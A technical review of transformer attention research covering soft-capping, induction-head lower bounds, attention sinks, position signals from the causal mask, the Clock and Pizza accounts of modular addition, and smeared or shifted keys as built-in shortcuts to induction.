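Soft-capping barely restricts how sharp attention can be. With the cap of 50 from *Gemma 2*, a raw logit of 12.9 becomes 12.6, which is enough to give one key 90% of the attention weight among 32,768 keys if the other logits are 0. Soft-capping also preserves the ranking of the keys, because tanh is an increasing function. But it compresses the gap between two large logits. Raw logits of 110 and 100 become 48.8 and 48.2, so the weaker key gets about 36% of the pair's combined weight instead of 0.005%. A model can avoid this by keeping its logits small, where the cap has little effect.

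Even without QK-norm, any head's logits lie in some finite range once training ends and the weights are fixed. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that with logits in a fixed range, every attention weight must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of keys grows. Headwise QK-norm makes that range depend only on the gains and the width of the head, rather than on the lengths of the query and key vectors.

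### Why induction normally takes two layers

The induction circuit described earlier uses heads in two different layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that a single layer cannot perform the same task unless it is very large. For a layer with $h$ heads, embeddings with $m$ entries and $p$ bits per number, $h \times m \times p$ must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text.

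Their proof turns the task into a message between two people. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, and Bob wants to know one of them without telling her which. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, they can build the sequence

0 **1** ? **0** 0 **1** ?

The bits in bold are Alice's. Bob supplies the symbol before each one and puts a question mark before the bit he wants. Both know that the sequence ends with another question mark. An induction head at that last position would find the earlier question mark and output the bit after it, which is the one Bob wants.

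Suppose one layer could do this. Its output is a weighted average, so it splits into a sum over Alice's positions and a sum over Bob's. For each head, Alice only needs to send the average value over her positions and their total weight. Bob then adds his own part and computes the answer. But Alice doesn't know which bit Bob wants, so her message must contain at least $k$ bits, where $k$ is about half the sequence length. The heads must therefore carry at least that many bits in total.

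Alice can prepare her part alone only because each key depends on a single token and its position. Queries, keys and values can otherwise be any function of the token and its position, so the limit still applies to a one-layer model with headwise QK-norm, RoPE or shared keys. Smeared keys avoid the limit because they mix the previous token into each key.

With two layers, the number of heads and the width can stay fixed, and only the precision has to grow, in proportion to the logarithm of the sequence length. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends this result to heads that match the last several tokens instead of just the current one.

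*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states the limit in terms of growth with length, so that a single layer fails if its size grows more slowly than the text. This places little constraint on one wide layer at ordinary lengths. A layer with 32 heads, 128 entries per head and 16 bits per number can carry 65,536 bits, so the limit doesn't rule out handling a few thousand tokens with a small alphabet. Training may still not find such a solution. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and colleagues (2023), who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on the task but succeeded with two layers.

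### When a softmax model needs an attention sink

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that attention sinks are unavoidable for one kind of task, so a better training recipe could not remove them in that case. Some heads in real models act only when a particular token appears. For example, Barbero and colleagues (2025) found a head in Google's Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the first token.

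Ran-Milo's task is a simple version of this behaviour. Each sequence begins with a start marker with no content, and one later token is the trigger. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all the tokens so far except the marker. Everywhere else it must output zero.

Softmax weights add up to one, so the head has to put weight on some token even at an ordinary position, where its output must be zero. If it puts a sizeable share on content tokens, their values must be close to zero. But the head uses those same values to compute the average at the trigger position. The start marker is the only token whose value can be zero without interfering with that average, so nearly all the weight has to go there.

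For a single-layer model whose error is small enough, the theorem requires a sink, with high probability, at every position except the trigger. For a model with several layers, it requires only that at least one layer have a sink at some position. When Ran-Milo trained a four-layer model with four heads per layer, one head put almost no weight on the marker while others developed clear sinks.

What the theorems imply for language models depends on their assumptions. The theorems cover attention layers with no feed-forward layers between them, treat each token's content as random and continuous, and measure the worst error over all inputs and positions. This worst-case condition is demanding. A language model that tolerates small errors might not need a sink late in a long text, because a head could spread its weight evenly over thousands of unrelated tokens, and its output would usually be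 close to a constant that later layers could subtract.

The proof applies to any attention design in which the weights in a row always sum to more than some positive constant and adding another key never raises an existing weight. QK-norm and soft-capping meet both conditions, so the proof still applies to them. It does not cover ReLU attention, which replaces the softmax with scores cut off at zero, because all the weights can then be zero. Ran-Milo constructs a ReLU version that solves the task perfectly with no weight on the marker. The proof also does not cover designs with an extra logit that belongs to no token, like the one in gpt-oss, because the weights on real tokens can then sum to almost zero. A gate can switch off the output instead, and adding gates has removed sinks in training runs.

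### How the causal mask supplies position

The causal mask is enough for a NoPE model to recover position. Suppose every text begins with a start marker, and one head gives equal weight to the current token and every token before it. If the marker has the value 1 and every other token has the value 0, the head's output at position $i$ is $1/i$. The output is 0.25 at the fourth token and 0.20 at the fifth, and later layers can use it as a position code.

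The code gets less precise at later positions. Outputs at neighbouring positions differ by 0.05 at position 4 but by only about one millionth at position 1,000. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with eight significant bits, neighbouring positions become indistinguishable after a few hundred tokens. A model could use several such heads to get a finer code.

Without the marker, or at least some variety in the text, a NoPE model cannot tell any two positions apart. If a text consists of one repeated token, every value in the first layer is the same, and so is every weighted average of those values. The same holds in each later layer.

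Kazemnejad and colleagues suggested that the mask might let a model imitate an explicit position encoding. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, argue for a cruder effect, in which the mask favours early tokens more with each layer. With three tokens and heads that weight all unmasked tokens equally, the first token contributes a third of the third token's output after one layer. The second token's output also contains a contribution from the first, so the first token's share of the third token's output rises to 61% after two layers and 79% after three.

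Wu and colleagues prove that this share approaches 100% as layers are added, for any bounded query and key weights. Attention windows slow the process but don't stop it. With a window of 4,096 tokens, information from the first token needs nine layers to reach position 32,768. The theorem leaves out feed-forward layers and the residual stream, which lets each token keep its own content, so the effect should be weaker in real models. The theorem is compatible with the $1/i$ construction. The construction shows that a model can compute a token's position, while the theorem describes how stacked attention changes the influence of early tokens, whether or not the model computes position.

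### Why a permitted mechanism may still not appear

Liao and Liang found a case where the ceiling on logits allowed a mechanism that training didn't produce. They trained models with 26 million parameters on artificial documents that state a fact several times and later update it. The model has to give the latest value. In a document of the maximum length, 224 tokens, putting 90% of the attention weight on one token requires a logit lead of 7.6. The heads are 64 entries wide and use headwise QK-norm, so the ceiling is 8 if the gains start at one and 32 if they start at two.

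When documents repeated the outdated value 16 times, models learned the task within 1,000 steps from either starting gain. With three repeats, both models that started with a gain of two had learned the task by step 5,000, but neither of the two that started with a gain of one learned it in 16,000 steps. Those two models ended at 9% and 19% accuracy, close to the 14% a model would get by always copying the value at a fixed distance from the end.

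By then, their ceilings had risen to 22.9 and 36.9, well above 7.6. Liao and Liang conclude that the available range of logits doesn't explain the failure, and they leave the cause open. But a head reaches its ceiling only by putting its whole signal on the entry with the largest gains. The average gains were 0.85 and 0.96, so a signal spread evenly over all 64 entries would have had a ceiling near 7.6 or below it. The range may therefore have mattered more than they allow. Even so, nothing prevented the gains from rising further. Liao and Liang raise the possibility that the learning rate had already fallen too far by the time the gains moved.

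Theory also cannot predict which mechanism a model will learn when its design permits several. In the main experiment, where the gains started at two, all 75 models reached at least 99.9% accuracy. The latest value was also always the rarest, so a model could succeed by tracking either recency or rarity. To separate the two rules, Liao and Liang edited test documents so that the outdated value became the rare one. In one setting, the edit moved the model towards the rarity rule's answer in 10% of documents for one seed, 48% for another and 98% for a third. All three models had the same architecture, so no theorem about what that architecture can compute could have predicted which rule each would favour.

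## Toy tasks: turning attention down changed how networks add, or seemed to

A learned mechanism is easiest to identify when the task is small enough that researchers can write each candidate mechanism as a formula. The standard example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. With the 59 numbers from 0 to 58, for instance, 40 + 30 is 11.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task with attention at different strengths. They concluded that strong and weak attention lead to two different algorithms. Later studies argue that these are the same algorithm.

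### A dial for attention strength

Each model reads two tokens, $a$ and $b$, through one attention layer with four heads and then a feed-forward layer. In every head, Zhong and colleagues replaced the attention matrix $A$ with

$$A' = \alpha A + (1-\alpha)J$$

where every entry of $J$ is 1. They call $\alpha$ the attention rate. At $\alpha = 1$ the head works as usual. At $\alpha = 0$ it gives both tokens the same weight whatever they are, so queries and keys have no effect, and the layer can only add the two embeddings after a fixed linear map.

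Turning attention all the way down also doubles the total weight, because each row of $A$ sums to one and each row of $J$ sums to two. The value and output matrices can compensate by shrinking, though this might affect how fast they learn. The optimiser, learning rate and number of training steps stayed the same throughout.

Because the dial sets the attention pattern by hand, the patterns are bound to differ. The open question is whether the mechanism differs too.

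### Two ways to add on a circle

After training, the embeddings of the 59 numbers often lie on circles. On one such circle, number $a$ sits at the angle $ka$:

$$E_a = (\cos ka,\ \sin ka), \qquad k = \frac{2\pi f}{59}$$

The whole number $f$ is the circle's frequency. A model usually has several circles with different frequencies and adds up the logits they produce.

The Clock algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found earlier in a transformer with ordinary attention, adds the two angles. This requires multiplying entries of one embedding by entries of the other:

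$$\cos k(a+b) = \cos ka \cos kb - \sin ka \sin kb$$
$$\sin k(a+b) = \sin ka \cos kb + \cos ka \sin kb$$

Attention can supply such products, because it multiplies values by weights that themselves depend on the tokens. The model then scores each candidate answer $c$ by taking the dot product of this point with $(\cos kc, \sin kc)$, which gives the logit

$$\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

This is largest when $c$ is the right answer.

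The Pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two embeddings, which uniform attention can do (up to a constant factor). By the usual identities for sums of sines and cosines,

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The average lies inside the circle, on a line at half the angle the model needs. Pairs with the same answer all land on the same line, but on both sides of the centre. The feed-forward layer therefore has to double the angle, so that opposite directions come to mean the same thing. It can do this with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. Its units are ReLUs, which pass positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero, and two of them make an absolute value. With $t = k(a+b)/2$, and a second such combination for the sine, the result is a point at the full angle $k(a+b)$, and the logit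 is

$$\left|\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos(k(a+b-c))$$

This is the Clock logit multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart $a$ and $b$ are.

A real feed-forward layer has hundreds of units, and Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how they share the doubling. Each unit responds to the averaged point along its own direction, given by a phase $\varphi$, and writes to the logits with twice that phase. If the phases are spread evenly, adding up the units approximates an integral:

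$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k(a+b)}{2} + \varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc + 2\varphi)\, d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

Each unit is like one thin rectangle under the curve. In the model they studied most closely, the sum differed from the integral by only 3 to 5%. They also trained models from 150 other seeds. In 100 of the 151 models, every unit read and wrote at the same frequency, and for 82% of the circles in those models the errors were below 10%. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same doubled phase in networks that have no attention layer and just add the embeddings, as one would expect if uniform attention only adds.

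### A sum on which the two disagree

Zhong and colleagues' main example with uniform attention has circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Take the sums 27 + 27 and 40 + 14, which both equal 54. The two formulas give these logits for the right answer:

| Frequency of circle | Clock, either sum | Pizza, 27 + 27 | Pizza, 40 + 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 44 | 1 | 1 | 0.34 |
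| Total | 3 | 3 | 0.90 |

On the circle with frequency 17, the numbers 40 and 14 are almost exactly opposite each other, so their average is very close to the centre and barely has a direction. The nearest wrong answers on that circle are 47 and 2. They score 0.0057 below the right answer under Clock, but only 0.00015 below it under Pizza. A Pizza model with only this circle would probably get 40 + 14 wrong, because even a very small error would be larger than that gap. A Clock model would have no more difficulty with 40 + 14 than with 27 + 27, where both numbers are at the same point on the circle.

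Zhong and colleagues ran this test by deleting all but one circle from the embeddings. With uniform attention, accuracy fell to zero at particular values of $a-b$ and to 32.8% overall. With ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on $a-b$. The Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the uniform-attention model's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

### What happened as the dial turned

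Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to classify many models automatically. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same $a-b$, divided by its spread over all pairs. A value near zero means that nearly all the variation comes from $a-b$, as expected for Pizza. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. A model that first adds the embeddings responds identically to both and scores 1, whereas multiplication generally breaks the symmetry.

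| | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|
| Example with uniform attention | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Example with ordinary attention | 0.85 | 0.33 |

They then trained one-layer models with attention rates drawn at random between 0 and 1 and widths between 32 and 512. Both measures switched sharply from Pizza-like to Clock-like values as the attention rate rose. Wider models switched at a higher attention rate, perhaps because widening a model strengthens its feed-forward layer more than its attention. The switch also appeared with a different activation function, with separate embeddings for the two tokens, and with an equals sign added to the input.

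But attention strength doesn't fully determine the result. At width 1,024, after several tries, Zhong and colleagues found a Pizza-like model with ordinary attention. In another run with ordinary attention, a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

The sharp boundary also describes only the models with circular embeddings, which made up 34% of the successful one-layer models and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers. The others reached perfect validation accuracy too, but their embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and nobody has worked out their algorithms in the same detail.

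### Clock-like outputs without Clock's attention

Both measures are indirect, and a model can get a Clock-like result without multiplying anything in its attention layer.

One way is to repair the weak cases. Zhong and colleagues noticed that their Pizza model had extra circles at twice the main frequencies, which contribute a term of the form

$$-\cos(k(a-b))\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

The term adds most to the correct answer's logit where the Pizza factor is zero. If a model adds 0.42 times this term to the Pizza logit, the factor in front of $\cos(k(a+b-c))$ varies between 0.42 and 0.72 instead of between 0 and 1. Yip and colleagues found that their feed-forward units produced a term of the same form. As a result, the Clock formula fitted their main model's logits better than the Pizza formula ($R^2$ of 0.98 against 0.86), even though the model's attention was uniform and so could not multiply embeddings.

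Removing the extra circles from Zhong and colleagues' finished model lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, so the repair hardly mattered there. They trained with weight decay 200 times as strong, which may have shrunk the repair term.

Networks with no attention can look even more like Clock. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, placed the two inputs side by side instead of adding them and passed them through ordinary feed-forward layers. Distance irrelevance was between 0.976 and 0.990 in every run, higher than in the ordinary-attention transformer. They also generated artificial logits from each formula and found that each set explained 81% of the variance in the other, so a fairly good fit to one formula is weak evidence against the other.

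Distance irrelevance has another weakness: because it is a ratio, it shows where the variation in the right answer's logit comes from but not how much there is. If that logit only moved between 99 and 101, and depended only on $a-b$, the score would be 0.

### The case for a single algorithm

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

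A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors except 1, so the networks use an approximate version. On the circle with frequency 17, the neighbours of 54 are 47 and 2, and a unit that responds strongly to 54 also responds to them. On the circle with frequency 3, its neighbours are 34 and 15. Each circle narrows the answer down to a group of numbers, and only 54 is near the middle of every group. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough to separate the right answer from the rest when adding modulo $n$, and the number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about that rate.

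Agreement between the two designs is unsurprising at this level. Both formulas add up waves that peak at the right answer, so both would count as the approximate algorithm even if attention played a completely different role in each. McCracken and colleagues compare this to breadth-first search, a method for exploring a network of links that programmers can implement with different data structures.

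Another of their results is more damaging to the original account. If attention had already added the angles, the first feed-forward units would receive a wave in $a+b$. Instead, in transformers with either kind of attention, most first-layer units receive roughly

$$\cos(ka + \varphi_a) + \cos(kb + \varphi_b)$$

This is the sum of a wave in $a$ and a wave in $b$, with no product term. McCracken and colleagues replaced the units' inputs with fitted sums of this form, and the networks remained accurate across a wide range of training settings.

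In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then took the inputs to all the first-layer units and, for each frequency, plotted one point for every pair $(a, b)$. The points should form a circle under Clock, because only the angle $k(a+b)$ matters, and a filled disc under Pizza, because the averages lie at all distances from the centre. They tested one model of each kind released by Zhong and colleagues, and both produced a disc, with two dimensions accounting for over 99% of the variance.

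They also trained 703 models of each of four designs and recorded which pair $(a, b)$ activated each unit most strongly. With both ordinary and uniform attention, these pairs clustered near $a = b$. By a standard statistical distance, the distributions of pairs for the two attention designs were about a fifth as far apart as either was from the distribution for networks that place the embeddings side by side. The paper concludes that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

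That conclusion goes somewhat too far. The theorem behind it assumes that every unit receives a sum of separate waves, which already rules out Clock, so the evidence has to come from the measurements. They show some multiplication in models with ordinary attention, where a few units also carry a wave in $a+b$. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe attention in these models as a weak non-linearity. When they recomputed the two older measures, the designs overlapped but still differed on average, most clearly in gradient symmetricity. They had trained the two designs with different learning rates and weight decay, so these runs can't show how much of the remaining difference comes from attention.

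On balance, the evidence supports the details of the Pizza account for networks with uniform attention. A network with ordinary attention seems to add in much the same way, except that attention does a little of the multiplication. Turning attention down probably changed how the computation was split between attention and the feed-forward layer, rather than the algorithm itself.

### Same mechanism at which level?

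Much of the disagreement is about how detailed a description has to be before two mechanisms count as different. At the finest level of detail, even two training runs of the same design differ if they start from different seeds. He and colleagues show that frequencies compete within each unit during training, and that the random starting weights determine which one dominates. Few people would say a network has a different mechanism because it uses frequency 12 instead of 17. It is harder to say whether Muşat's three lookup models, whose circuits differed between seeds, have different mechanisms.

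Sager and colleagues distinguish an algorithm from the circuit that implements it, and find that differences in the circuit can have practical consequences even when the algorithm is the same. They changed only how the training signal was shared among units, which spread the same algorithm over about 254 of a layer's 256 units instead of about 154. The wider circuit held up better when units were deleted at random, while the compact one adapted to subtraction about twice as fast.

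Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that the question has no answer until someone chooses a level of description, because one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can have many circuits. They propose a test that doesn't require naming the algorithm. It creates a variant of a model by changing parts that don't matter for the task. If the variant's internal representations resemble the original model's no more than they resemble another model's, the original and the other model count as equivalent.

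Among six hand-built solutions to a sorting-type problem, the four that sort the numbers had an average agreement of 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the two that count them. The test therefore detects related solutions as well as identical ones.

Comparing attention designs requires a description of the algorithm that includes what attention contributes. The approximate remainder algorithm doesn't include this, so it would look the same whether attention multiplied or only added. Because Clock and Pizza specify attention's role, they are the more useful hypotheses here, even if few trained networks match Clock exactly.

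### What carries over to language models

The attention rate has no close counterpart in a language model. With two tokens, uniform attention loses little because both are always relevant. Retrieving one fact from a long text takes sharp attention, so we can't infer anything about larger models from the rate at which these small ones switched.

Circular representations of numbers also appear in at least one language model. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that GPT-J, an older open model, represents numbers on helices, which are circles stretched along a line. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 combine the helices for $a$ and $b$ into one for $a+b$, and later layers turn that into an answer. The paper calls this the Clock algorithm because the model computes a helix for the sum. But Pizza also produces a point at the angle $k(a+b)$, though its distance from the center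 varies, and in GPT-J the feed-forward layers build the sum. This evidence alone doesn't show that GPT-J multiplies rather than averaging and doubling as a Pizza network would.

The one-step algorithm for modular addition carries over less well. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Llama-3.1-8B handles hours, days and months, which wrap around like the sums in the toy task. Asked for the month six months after August, Llama uses its ordinary base-10 addition to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than adding modulo 12 directly. It had already learned to add ordinary numbers and could reuse that mechanism, whereas a network trained only on modular sums has to learn one from scratch.

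## Smeared keys and other built-in shortcuts to induction heads

Names and phrases recur in almost every text, and a model predicts the repeats much better if it can look up what followed them last time. Induction heads do this lookup. Researchers understand its steps well enough to build one of them into the attention layer by hand, and can then compare how the rest of the circuit forms with and without it.

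### The ordinary route takes two heads

In *Anna Kern met Anna*, the induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer, because without it the key at *Kern* would contain nothing about the previous token. *Momentum Attention* (2026) calls this the composition constraint. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies this pair of heads in its smallest form, a model with two attention layers and one head in each. The first head uses position to find the previous token.

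In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research describes how his team tested this account in two-layer attention-only models. They replaced a head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss remained. For the first head, attending exactly to the previous token preserved 99%. For the induction head, attending only to the first token and to exact matches preserved about 65%, and including matches on the last two tokens added another 10%. The first head therefore does little more than shift information by one place, which makes it easier to build in by hand than the induction head.

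Models can perform induction in at least one other way. GPT-2 adds position vectors to the residual stream, and Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that it uses them for induction. An early head finds the previous *Anna* and copies its position, and a later head moves that position forward by one to reach *Kern*. In this method, the early head's output feeds the later head's query instead of its key. Olsson and colleagues' own models keep position out of the residual stream, so those models can't use this method.

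### Blending each key with the one before it

Smeared keys do the shifting without a first head. Each head blends the key at position $j$ with the key at the position before it:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is one trained number per head, and the logistic function $\sigma$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The first token keeps its own key.

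The text *Yesterday Anna Kern met Anna* has the form A B ... A. Suppose the query at the last token has a logit of 6 with the unblended key of *Anna* and 0 with every other unblended key. The table shows what the head does for four values of $\sigma(\alpha)$.

| Share of own key, $\sigma(\alpha)$ | Logit at first *Anna* | Logit at *Kern* | Logit at second *Anna* | Weight on *Kern* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
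| 1 (ordinary keys) | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 32% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 98% |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 99% |

In the last row every key has moved one place to the right, so *Kern* carries the key of *Anna*. The values haven't moved, so the head copies *Kern*. A single head in one layer has performed induction, and the one-layer limit that Sanford and colleagues proved doesn't apply.

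With an even blend, *Kern* ties with both copies of *Anna*, so training has to push $\alpha$ well below zero for the head to favor *Kern*. A head with such a low $\alpha$ can no longer attend to *Anna* itself by matching, but this matters little in a layer with a dozen heads, because each has its own $\alpha$.

### In-context learning arrived in one-layer models

Olsson and colleagues trained smeared-key models with one and two layers, each paired with a control that had ordinary keys but was otherwise trained identically. The models had 12 heads per layer and a 768-dimensional residual stream. Smearing added only 12 parameters per layer, so each pair was unusually closely matched. The researchers trained each model on about 10 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint about every 50 million, often enough to show fairly precisely when a change happened.

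They measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model gains from earlier text, as the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th. In ordinary models with two or more layers, the size of this difference jumps from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training. A gap of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th, on a geometric average. The jump usually comes between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, but at about 1 to 3 billion in small models like the ones in this experiment. Induction heads form at the same time. The jump never occurs in ordinary one-layer models.

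With smeared keys, the one-layer model showed the improvement in in-context learning score. The two-layer model showed it earlier than its control did, and its induction heads also formed earlier.

With smeared keys, a one-layer model shows the jump, though it has no earlier attention layer whose heads it could combine with its own. This also weakens a rival explanation that Olsson and colleagues raised themselves, that the window is when a model learns to combine heads across layers and that induction is only one of many abilities that follow.

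Olsson and colleagues grade the experiment as medium evidence for small models and weak evidence for large ones. They conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning. Larger models may have other mechanisms, and the mechanism may change later in training. The "weak" rating seems fair or even generous, because no smeared-key model had more than two layers.

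They trained each model only once. The one-layer result, a change from no jump to a clear jump, is hard to attribute to a lucky seed. A lucky seed could more easily explain the two-layer result, a modest shift in timing, although Trott's finding that previous-token heads appear at almost the same point in every seed makes this less likely.

A larger concern is that smeared keys make other things easier besides induction. At the word *said*, for example, a head could attend to whatever name followed *Mrs*. The head would improve late predictions without matching the current token to an earlier one, so some of the gain in the score may come from heads that don't do induction.

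### What smearing changed

Smeared keys changed when induction heads formed in the two-layer model. In the one-layer model, they changed the form of the circuit, because a step that normally takes a separate head now happens inside the key. The algorithm is still to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. A plot of the induction head's attention would also look the same as in an ordinary model, with a bright spot at *Kern*, even though a different computation produces it.

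The function is the same, and only the connections have changed, since the link from a previous-token head is gone. Describing this as a different circuit for the same algorithm is more informative than asking whether "the mechanism" changed.

The circuit in a two-layer model with smeared keys is harder to identify, because the model can use either the shortcut or previous-token heads. The early onset suggests that it starts with the shortcut, but it could still build previous-token heads later. Knocking out all of those heads at once would show which circuit it uses.

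### Why supplying one step moves the onset

A later study, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024), shows why a small change in the keys can affect timing so much. The researchers trained two-layer attention-only models on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence shows two labeled characters, then a third of the same class as one of them, which the model must label. The labels are random in every sequence, so the model can find the answer only in the context. It first learned to guess between the two labels it had seen, stayed at about 50% accuracy for a long time, and then improved suddenly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

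Singh and colleagues then retrained the model with some steps of the circuit already in place. They call this clamping. At every training step, they overwrite chosen activations with the values that a finished circuit would produce, and the model learns the rest. For simplicity, they left only one head active in the second layer.

| Steps supplied from the start | How the model learned the rest |
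|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop in loss lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Similar plateau and drop |
| Attention to the previous token, and copying it forward | Much sharper drop, lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Brief plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| All the steps for matching | Smooth decline with no sudden drop |
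| The whole first-layer head, and copying the label to the output | Nearly smooth decline |

From this they identify three interacting subcircuits. One carries the previous token forward, one matches queries to keys, and one copies the label to the output. The model learns each one smoothly when the other two are in place, and the sudden change appears only when it has to learn at least two together.

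Their explanation is that the parts multiply. In the simplest version, three numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ have to reach a product of 1, with the loss

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1-abc)$$

Each of $a$, $b$ and $c$ has almost no gradient while the other two are small. If all three start at 0.1, the product takes 9.1 units of time to reach one half. With $c$ fixed at 1 from the start, it takes 2.3 units, and with both $b$ and $c$ fixed at 1, it takes 0.6. Supplying one part speeds up learning of the others because it makes their gradients larger.

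Smeared keys supply roughly the first subcircuit. The head still has to learn its $\alpha$, a single number, but unless $\alpha$ starts very high, every key already contains some of the previous token at the start of training. The head also doesn't have to learn where in the residual stream an earlier head has written its copy. This fits the second and third rows of the table, where a perfect previous-token pattern alone made little difference and the gain came only when the copied content was also in place. Plots of attention to the previous token would not have shown this difference.

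The comparison is limited because Singh and colleagues used a small artificial task and their clamps supplied a perfect first layer. In their experiments, more character classes delayed the matching subcircuit, and more labels delayed the copying one. This suggests that smeared keys should bring the onset of induction heads forward by less when copying is the slow part.

Singh and colleagues also give a reason to interpret knockouts cautiously. In the full model, removing the strongest of the eight second-layer heads lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other single head barely affected it. Accuracy was 98% with only the strongest head, and the same with only the other seven. They also found three previous-token heads with overlapping connections to the induction heads. If removing a previous-token head from a model with smeared keys had no effect, the reason could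 be either the shortcut or a backup head.

### Shifted keys and values in larger models

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, extended the idea to values:

$$\hat{k}_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}$$

Xu and colleagues combine each token's key and value with those of the previous token, using key coefficients $\alpha_1, \alpha_2$ and value coefficients $\beta_1, \beta_2$ that can take any value. Smeared keys are the special case in which the values are unchanged and the two key coefficients are positive and sum to one. A head performs induction when it uses the previous token's key with the current token's value, or $(\alpha_1, \alpha_2, \beta_1, \beta_2) = (0, 1, 1, 0)$. Xu and colleagues prove that one such layer can represent an idealised induction head exactly, while the two-layer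 construction they compare it with needs twice the width and only approximates the head.

On random sequences with repeated tokens, the one-layer model with shifting learned induction perfectly and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model with twice as many parameters. Adding two more layers to the ordinary model didn't speed it up, and an ordinary one-layer model did poorly. In a control task, the model had to memorise which token follows each of about 200 fixed pairs. Shifting made no difference on this task, so its advantage in the toy experiments was specific to induction and not a general gain in learning speed.

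The evidence from language models is less specific to induction. At 2.9 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the average benchmark score was 38.6 with shifting and 36.5 without. At 19 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, it was 38.8 with shifting and 38.1 without. In five pairs of runs at 1.5 billion parameters, with the same seeds within each pair, training loss was always lower with shifting. But shifting also made training more stable. At a learning rate of 0.01, all five models without shifting diverged, while all five with it converged. Some of the gain at normal learning rates may therefore come from easier optimisation instead of easier induction.

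Xu and colleagues examined the 2.9-billion-parameter model's coefficients, but not what its heads attend to. The table sorts the model's 128 key-value pairs by which token has the larger coefficient.

| | Current token's key | Previous token's key |
|---|---|---|
| **Current token's value** | 50 | 17 |
| **Previous token's value** | 9 | 52 |

Only the 17 pairs in the upper-right cell lean towards induction. The starting coefficients were random and independent, so chance would have put about 32 pairs there. Training moved pairs out of that cell and towards the diagonal, where a head takes its key and value from the same token. A model may not need many induction heads, so 17 pairs could be enough. Still, most of the model's use of shifting doesn't look like the shortcut that motivated the design. One pair in layer 17 has a negative coefficient, so it subtracts part of the previous token's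 value from the current token's value.

### Canon layers and short convolutions

A short convolution does the same kind of blending over several tokens and with separate weights for each entry of the vector. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave a version of this the name Canon layers, after the musical form in which a melody returns after a delay. In a Transformer, with $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, a Canon layer computes

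$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{m=0}^{3} w_m \odot h_{t-m}$$

The full recipe applies it in four places in each layer: before attention; to the queries, keys and values; before the feed-forward layer; and inside the feed-forward layer. Allen-Zhu reports that on synthetic tasks it doubled the number of reasoning steps a model could handle.

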